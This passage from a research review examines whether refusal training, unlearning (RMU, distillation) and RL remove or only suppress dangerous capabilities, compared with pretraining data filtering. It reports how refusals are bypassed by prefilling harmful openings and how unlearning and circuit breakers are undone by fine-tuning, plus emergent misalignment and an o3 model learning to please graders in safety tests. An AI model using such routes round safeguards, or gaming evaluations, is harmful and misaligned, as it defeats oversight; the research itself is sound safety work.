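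The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with similar words. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening phrases more likely.

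Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat models' probabilities differed from those of the base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it, and the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than half as the supplied opening got longer. Small amounts of further training can also undo refusals, and such training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

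Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods cause this. People who write example answers have no reason to start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has one to penalise.

Changing the training can extend its effect further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This model differed more from its base model later in the answer and often resisted attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from dividing preference training into stages. The paper's measure of suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers averaged 9.0 across three models after staged training, compared with 3.3 after standard training.

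Existing models may also hold information that their outputs don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a probe could detect harmful content more and more clearly as an answer went on, if the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. The models' internal activity therefore distinguished harmful text from harmless text well after the first few words, even when the models continued to write harmful text.

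Stopping a model partway through an answer makes misuse harder, but the model may still have the knowledge to finish it. These experiments measure how far suppression extends and do not test whether the knowledge has been removed.

Shallow refusal also does not prove that all post-training is superficial. Some explanations hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. Ulurmak and Kurban, whose review covers work up to June 2026, treat these explanations as unsettled hypotheses about particular models and interventions. Even if refusal depended on a few words or neurons in every model, reinforcement learning on mathematics could still work quite differently.

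### How RMU tries to remove knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place because it isn't designed to delete it. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, so it is a fairer test of whether late training can remove a capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a widely used unlearning method and a benchmark to measure its success. The benchmark has roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts chose questions that test knowledge that is related to weapons development or a step towards it, and left out the most sensitive material.

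The method is called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It needs a "forget" collection of text on the dangerous subject, such as biology papers, and a "retain" collection of harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles. It also needs a frozen copy of the model for comparison. Before training, RMU picks a random direction $u$ in the internal activity of one layer and keeps it fixed. It then adjusts the model to minimise

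$$\|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity when the model reads a piece of text, $c$ sets how far to push that activity, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. The first term pushes the activity for dangerous text towards the random direction. The second keeps the activity for harmless text close to that of the frozen copy. Training changes only the weights in that layer and the two before it.

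When the finished model processes text about a dangerous subject, its later layers receive a largely meaningless signal, so the model guesses or produces gibberish. On other subjects, those layers receive roughly the same signal as before.

One version of the paper calls the method CUT and uses a more deliberate direction. It compares the activity produced by "You are a novice at" a subject with that produced by "You are an expert at" it, and pushes the model from expert towards novice. That version gives these results, where a score of 25 per cent is what guessing would achieve:

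| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Overall MMLU accuracy dropped only slightly, but accuracy fell sharply in the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security. It held up in college biology and computer science. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing the network's activity without distinguishing between features, which is a problem where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

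Li and colleagues argued that their method had done more than hide the knowledge. They trained probes on every layer to pick the right answers, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answer to one question from each of two subjects. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi model but produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the altered one.

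The probe result is weaker than it looks because a probe reads a network's activity and not its weights. The layers before the altered ones had not changed, so their activity was the same as in the original model. The later layers also kept their original weights but received a different input, so a probe can fail there even if those layers could still use the knowledge when given the right input. The search for prompts was a harder test, but it covered only two questions and did not change the weights.

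RMU remains a standard point of comparison. On its larger models, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its new method only with RMU and measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP questions. A score near 25 per cent is good evidence that a model will not answer such questions in ordinary use, but it isn't enough to tell whether the knowledge has gone.

### Why quick relearning needs a control

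Relearning tests allow the weights to change. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran them on RMU and two other unlearning methods, gradient difference and maximum entropy. Gradient difference trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting the rest well. Maximum entropy trains it to treat all next tokens as equally likely whenever it reads unwanted text. All three methods suppressed the unwanted abilities, but further training quickly restored them. Two methods intended to resist relearning also lost much of their effect when this training went on longer.

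Quickly regaining an unlearned ability does not prove that a model had it all along. A model that has unlearned dangerous virology usually still knows a lot of ordinary biology, and may need only a few examples to work out the virology from that. Similarly, someone with a chemistry degree could learn an unfamiliar reaction in an afternoon.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Safe Data* that models can acquire a dangerous ability from related knowledge. They trained small models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the dangerous ability was naming a drug that would cause a given harm. They removed all examples of this from one model's training data, but the data still described the harmful effects of drugs and included examples of naming a drug for a beneficial effect. When they bypassed the model's refusals, it gave the dangerous answers about 31 per cent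 of the time in one test and 43 per cent in another, apparently by combining the two kinds of harmless knowledge. Removing the descriptions of harmful effects as well brought both figures close to zero, but the model's accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

A control model that never saw the unwanted material can show whether fine-tuning recovers an unlearned model's hidden knowledge or quickly teaches it the material again. Suppose fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score on dangerous questions from 25 to 60 per cent. The rise would be strong evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed if the same fine-tuning took the control to just 30 per cent, but it would be no evidence of suppression if the control also reached 60.

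*SoK* describes an experiment with such a control, in which researchers tried to make image classifiers forget one category of image and then tested how easily it came back. Classifiers altered by two methods, gradient ascent and influence functions, behaved differently from a classifier retrained without that category. A classifier given only further training on the remaining images behaved much like the retrained one, so late training does not always fail this test. But the researchers had altered the images in that category to make them hard to learn from, so the classifiers had learned little about it to begin with.

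Very few researchers can make this comparison with a released language model, because they would have to repeat its pretraining on filtered data. Some have trained filtered models and compared them with models treated with RMU. Lee, Foote and colleagues instead used networks small enough that they could train the filtered control themselves.

### Copying an unlearned model

Their main experiment closely resembles the German example. They trained a network of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then used distillation, which means training one network to copy another's outputs, to make the bilingual network match the control on both languages until the two gave almost identical probabilities. They also distilled the control into a new network that started from random weights.

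All three networks now behaved almost identically, so testing their outputs would not reveal which one had once learned Korean. The researchers then trained each network on Korean text for 500 steps, using several learning rates and recording the fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual network learned Korean much faster than the control, while the new network learned it at about the same speed. An equivalent experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities, had the same result.

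This is strong evidence that much of the Korean had remained in the original weights. The two copies had learned the same behaviour from the same source, and the important difference was their starting weights. Related knowledge can't easily explain the gap, because the control and the new copy had the same knowledge of English. The original network may have kept only partial knowledge of Korean spelling or grammar, rather than whole words and sentences, but that would also speed up learning and would still be left over from its earlier training.

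The result also suggests a limit on training that only targets outputs. The bilingual network learned to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, which is about the best result such training could achieve, but it still kept knowledge that its outputs did not reveal.

In practice a developer would not have the control network trained on filtered data. If it did, it could release that network. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first and then trained a new network to copy the result. The new network kept the wanted abilities and took much longer to relearn the unwanted ones, in some cases almost as long as a network trained on filtered data. If an unlearned model writes no Korean, its copy has very little Korean to learn from, even though the unlearned model's weights may still hold knowledge of the language.

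The copy can be no better than the model it learns from. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU worked less well than maximum entropy. It left the first model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for maximum entropy. Copying the RMU model still slowed relearning, but by less.

Training a new network costs far more than ordinary unlearning. To reduce the cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned network and then repairing it by distillation. They shrank all of its weights and added random noise:

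$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original network to destroy. Greater damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably in the language experiment, while the arithmetic experiment needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require labelling all of it.

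The researchers then tested the method on a released model, Gemma 2 2B, using WMDP. They shrank its weights by a quarter, added no noise and repaired it by distillation. Across seven kinds of relearning test, the model relearned the dangerous knowledge more slowly than after RMU or maximum entropy alone. However, its MMLU score fell by about 5 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much data as Gemma's pretraining. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the dangerous material, so they can't tell how much of the remaining knowledge the method removed.

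## Evidence that late training can change a model deeply

Unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, but other kinds of late training may change a model more deeply. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says it is a mistake to see fine-tuning and RLHF as "superficial filters on a neutral core". Some products include a separate filter, such as a program that reads each answer and blocks it if necessary, which the operator can switch off without changing the model. But fine-tuning and RLHF adjust the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate safety layer to remove. Lin adds that no neutral core exists, because pretraining data has its own biases and gaps.

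Sharkey and colleagues wrote that RLHF can "drastically change" a system's absolute capabilities. This is a stronger claim than saying that RLHF changes behaviour, since merely teaching a system to refuse would not change those capabilities. They cite the papers that introduced these training methods and offer no measurements of their own. They recommend that the need for an audit depend on how much capability a training stage may add, even if the stage makes few updates to the weights.

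Shared weights make deep changes possible but don't show that they happen. Lin's own example, the open model DeepSeek-R1, is a mixed case. R1 refuses many questions on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or gives the Chinese government's line. Some of this censorship is in the weights and some is in filters around the official app. Outside groups reduced the part in the weights, some by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers and others by finding and removing the parameters most associated with censorship. Removing parameters presumably can't reteach a model facts, as fine-tuning can, so if the models edited this way answered accurately, R1 must have kept the knowledge all along.

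### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of the evidence on whether late training adds abilities comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, because a program can count how many problems a model solves before and after. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

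$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5 per cent of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, and its pass@100 is 99.4 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen to 72 per cent, while its pass@100 has fallen to 80 per cent. An ordinary test, which allows one attempt per problem, would show a large improvement, even though the model now solves fewer of the problems when it has 100 attempts at each.

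Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

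They concluded that the methods in use at the time made correct answers more frequent without adding fundamentally new reasoning. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep a model close to its starting point. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve and do not expand it.

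A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But a further 2,000 training steps, after progress had apparently stopped, raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent on a lenient measure. The researchers interpret this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning, on top of a larger improvement in formatting.

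One objection to these results is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this stricter measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts.

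Guessing probably does not explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one correct solution for five of the six they could judge. The same pattern appeared in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. They also found that a model distilled on a stronger model's reasoning scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so their doubts about late training applied only to reinforcement learning.

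### Skills that the starting model did not show

Other experiments use unfamiliar tasks, whose full solutions are less likely to have appeared in the pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate functions for transforming strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one after another. For example, if one function reversed a string and another removed its vowels, the combination would do both. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than those in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps. Next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

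Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because the model never produced a complete solution to reward.

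The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. With the paper's default settings, those 450 steps would have involved almost 350,000 attempts.

The original model could have scored zero in 128 attempts and still had a small chance of success. If it solved each puzzle once in 100,000 attempts, it would most likely still score zero on a test of 100 puzzles. In the formula for RLHF with a KL penalty, training can only multiply probabilities already above zero, so in a strict sense even this result could be amplification. But a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is of little use, so in practice the training gave it a new ability.

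In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) checked every step their model took, so they could see more of what changed. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, although each level had only 16 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably reach solutions at those levels within 16 attempts.

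The model did this by learning shortcuts. Two of the original rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", and the trained model learned to combine them, turning "bae" directly into "a". Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers worked less well than reinforcement learning, because those answers often contained invalid shortcuts, which the model learned to copy. Reinforcement learning also compared successful attempts with failed ones. Training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits produced a similar improvement.

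The string-rewriting result depends partly on a limit of 256 tokens per answer. At the harder levels, the ordinary step-by-step solution did not fit within that limit, so the base model may have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens. With a higher limit, it might have solved them without any new shortcuts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge during reinforcement learning. They used an unfamiliar version of arithmetic with two types of problem, one easier to solve by working forwards and the other by working backwards. Models fine-tuned on only one strategy levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent accuracy during reinforcement learning on longer problems. A model fine-tuned on both started with similar accuracy but reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because it learned which strategy to use for which problem. Reinforcement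 learning also made existing strategies more reliable on longer problems. The runs were fairly short and trained a small set of added parameters, so they are weak evidence about what strategies might emerge in a much longer run.

### What decides the result

The conflicting results seem to depend mostly on what the model can do at the start. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this by pretraining small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, improved pass@128 on problems beyond the original range. The gains disappeared when the training problems were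 too easy or too hard.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning could extend a model's skills to a new setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. Reinforcement learning failed to do this when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two. The model had 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the 1 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere. But the result suggests that a small amount of simple material on a dangerous subject could be enough for later training to build on.

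Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard method has nothing to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning. If a model attempts a problem 16 times, with a one in 1,000 chance of success each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only 1.6 per cent. Partial credit, easier problems or a few worked examples can overcome this difficulty.

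Small improvements in basic steps can also add up to what looks like a new skill, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) favours this explanation. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, the model will succeed 36 per cent of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

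Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins, namely how often the model already solves the whole task and how well it performs each part separately. In experiments with three small models, performing every part reliably was not enough. Some models made no progress because they never produced a complete solution during training, but a modest amount of training on combined tasks allowed reinforcement learning to work. Qu's framework fits most of the other results:

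| What the model can do at the start | What reinforcement learning tends to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solves the whole task | Makes success more frequent | Most tests by Yue and colleagues |
| Performs the parts but rarely combines them | Can build the combination if some attempts earn a reward | String functions in Yuan and colleagues |
| Lacks some of the parts | Achieves little until other training supplies them | Unfamiliar settings in Zhang and colleagues |

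Dangerous abilities could fall into any of these groups. A model might already know how to describe a simple attack on a computer network but almost never complete the dozens of steps needed to carry one out. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks might then make it much better at completing those steps.

### How much training now comes late

None of these experiments used models above 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model overtake its base. Developers have since used much more. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, progress came mainly from pretraining until about 2023, and pretraining grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The focus then moved to reinforcement learning.

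DeepSeek spent very little on post-training V3, but for a later model it spent more than 10 per cent of that model's pretraining cost on post-training. Cursor built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, using 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Cursor reports that coding ability kept improving as training continued, with the largest gains on difficult tasks.

The highest published share is still Cursor's 85 per cent for Composer 2.5. That would be almost six times the computation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* confirms that part of Cursor's share was further pretraining on a large collection of code.

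Figures for the largest developers are harder to find. SemiAnalysis, a trade newsletter, says OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's main models came from training after that base was finished. Epoch AI, a research group, says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

The share also depends on whether one counts hours of chip time or calculations. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time writing answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning involves half as many calculations as an hour of pretraining.

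It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning's share of training compute will keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share rises as the compute budget grows. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model, finds that it rises and then falls, and that pretraining always takes the largest share.

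This evidence weakens arguments that late training must be shallow because there is so little of it. Ji and colleagues, for example, base such an argument on the relative sizes of the early and late training datasets.

However, even a huge amount of computation late in training could add fairly little information to a model. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to predict, whereas in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, an attempt may run to 16,000 tokens and the reward at the end contains at most one bit of information. Still, the work on task complexity shows that a little information can make an ability far easier to use.

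### Changes that spread beyond the training task

Late training can also change a model's propensities far beyond the task it was meant to teach. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, though neither appeared in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

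In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

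GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two. Misalignment was generally worse in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

The apparent threshold of about 200 billion parameters is unlikely to hold generally. He et al. produced the same effect in the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, though they trained and scored the model differently.

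Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions of the models saved during fine-tuning. On average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last version before misalignment appeared. Misalignment could still appear early in the run, and in one run DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe version was from step 8 of 40. A version counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from its secure-code twin, so smaller changes may have begun sooner.

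Stopping training early is therefore a possible remedy, and so is lowering the learning rate. For GPT-4o, cutting the rate to 3 per cent of its original value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the coding task.

A broad change in behaviour may still be a small change inside the network. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Giordani and colleagues (2025), who found that the internal activity behind misaligned answers closely matched a direction already present in the base model. Fine-tuning may have pushed the model along that direction without creating anything new. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, which Schreiber and Goldstein take as a sign that fine-tuning eroded earlier alignment. If so, emergent misalignment would partly be the result of fine-tuning undoing alignment training that was itself applied late.

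In the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced a different kind of broad change, making the model depend more on what it believed its grader wanted. Pleasing the grader helps with almost any graded task, which may be why the tendency grew during a long and varied run. A model with this tendency might also behave well in a safety test because it expects the graders to reward that, so the test would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. These findings come from a single training run, though.

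### Adding abilities and deleting them

The results on reinforcement learning make it hard to argue that late training adds little, but they are not evidence that it deletes abilities. A model trained to solve Manufactoria puzzles is rewarded for solving them, and the reward does not depend on whether it forgets virology. Emergent misalignment is not evidence of deletion either, because a model that starts threatening people presumably still has the ability to be polite.

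The fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues observed is the closest thing to deletion in these experiments. After reinforcement learning, the model failed more problems on all 256 attempts. This was partly because its answers had become less varied, and making them more random restored a little of the lost range. But Yue and colleagues did not test whether a few worked examples or a short period of further training would restore the rest, so the model may still have had the ability to solve those problems. Also, no one chose which problems the model stopped solving, whereas a developer would need to remove one particular ability.

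A model can also cross a capability threshold during post-training. Qwen3-4B solved none of Sun and colleagues' puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but later learned to solve the whole family. If the task had been dangerous, a careful test of the original model would have found nothing to worry about. An ability that emerges this way might depend on component skills that are harmless separately and useful for many other things. Returning to a version saved before post-training would remove the finished ability but leave those skills, and similar training could combine them again.

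## Experiments that vary when the mitigation is applied

The most direct way to find out whether timing matters is to train similar models, apply a mitigation at different points in training and compare the results. Because this usually means pretraining new models, most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones. Some test mitigations meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and others test mitigations meant to give it safer propensities. Early mitigations have a clearer advantage for knowledge than for propensities.

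### Filtering dangerous biology out of the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which means removing dangerous material from the data before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including 50 billion in mid-training, and varied how much text related to biological weapons they filtered out.

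Running a good classifier on every document would take a lot of computation, so the filter first checks each document for keywords. A language model compiled the keyword list from 24,453 biology documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training data. A small neural network then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain dangerous knowledge. It should let through a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but block instructions for creating a pathogen. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

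The researchers also tried a cruder version that skipped the neural network and dropped every document the keyword list flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless, but the model did no worse on general tests.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. At first the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, while filtering lowered scores more when the model did not see the answer options.

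The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology documents. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the post-training methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The filtered models serve as a control, which most relearning tests on released models lack, so this is strong evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

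Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included that abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find much of the information its developer removed.

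O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 300 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.05 per cent of their models' training data, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Their models had no instruction training, and the tests covered knowledge of biology rather than the ability to carry out a project.

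### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or remove a whole article, even if only one paragraph in it is dangerous. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. A stricter version, called token removal, also replaced each of them with a blank marker.

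The effect was measured by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation used for the model with token removal, and about 1/30 of that used for the model with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, even though RMU had initially made the model much worse at medical text. But undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The advantage of acting early therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the filter removes the subject.

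Filtering may leave a model knowing too little about a subject to recognise which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

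They suggest that the model with token removal learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would let it refuse a whole subject but not make distinctions within it. Probes on the filtered models were indeed worse at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

Filtering also depends on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can compensate, but the model then loses more of its other knowledge. They warn that although filtering has worked better in larger models so far, this trend might reverse, since a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

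### Training against a subject during pretraining

A developer can also use the removed documents as examples of what the model should not learn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ranked documents by how medical they were and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it applied one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the text less well.

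Gradient ascent tends to damage a model's other abilities when it is applied after pretraining. It did much less damage in this experiment, possibly because ordinary training continued between the gradient ascent steps and kept reinforcing useful predictions. In the largest model, the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in a model trained with no filtering.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

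| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

RMU does better than document filtering in this table because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already trained on filtered data. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of that model's pretraining data.

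These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments define recovery differently. The document-filtered models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and far too little to teach medicine. Much of their improvement probably came from learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the models could answer specialist questions. On medical questions, the largest DETER model stayed worse than the document-filtered model throughout fine-tuning, although the token-filtered model had become about equally resistant by the end.

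Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, while keeping the number of suppression steps the same. In the 521-million-parameter model, relearning took 16 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone when suppression started 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as many when it started at the beginning. But the later start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They suggest that early in training a model has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, which makes medicine hard to target, and that larger models may separate them sooner. A start at 60 per cent is still early compared with most unlearning, because 40 per cent of pretraining remains.

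### The effect of rescaling the weights

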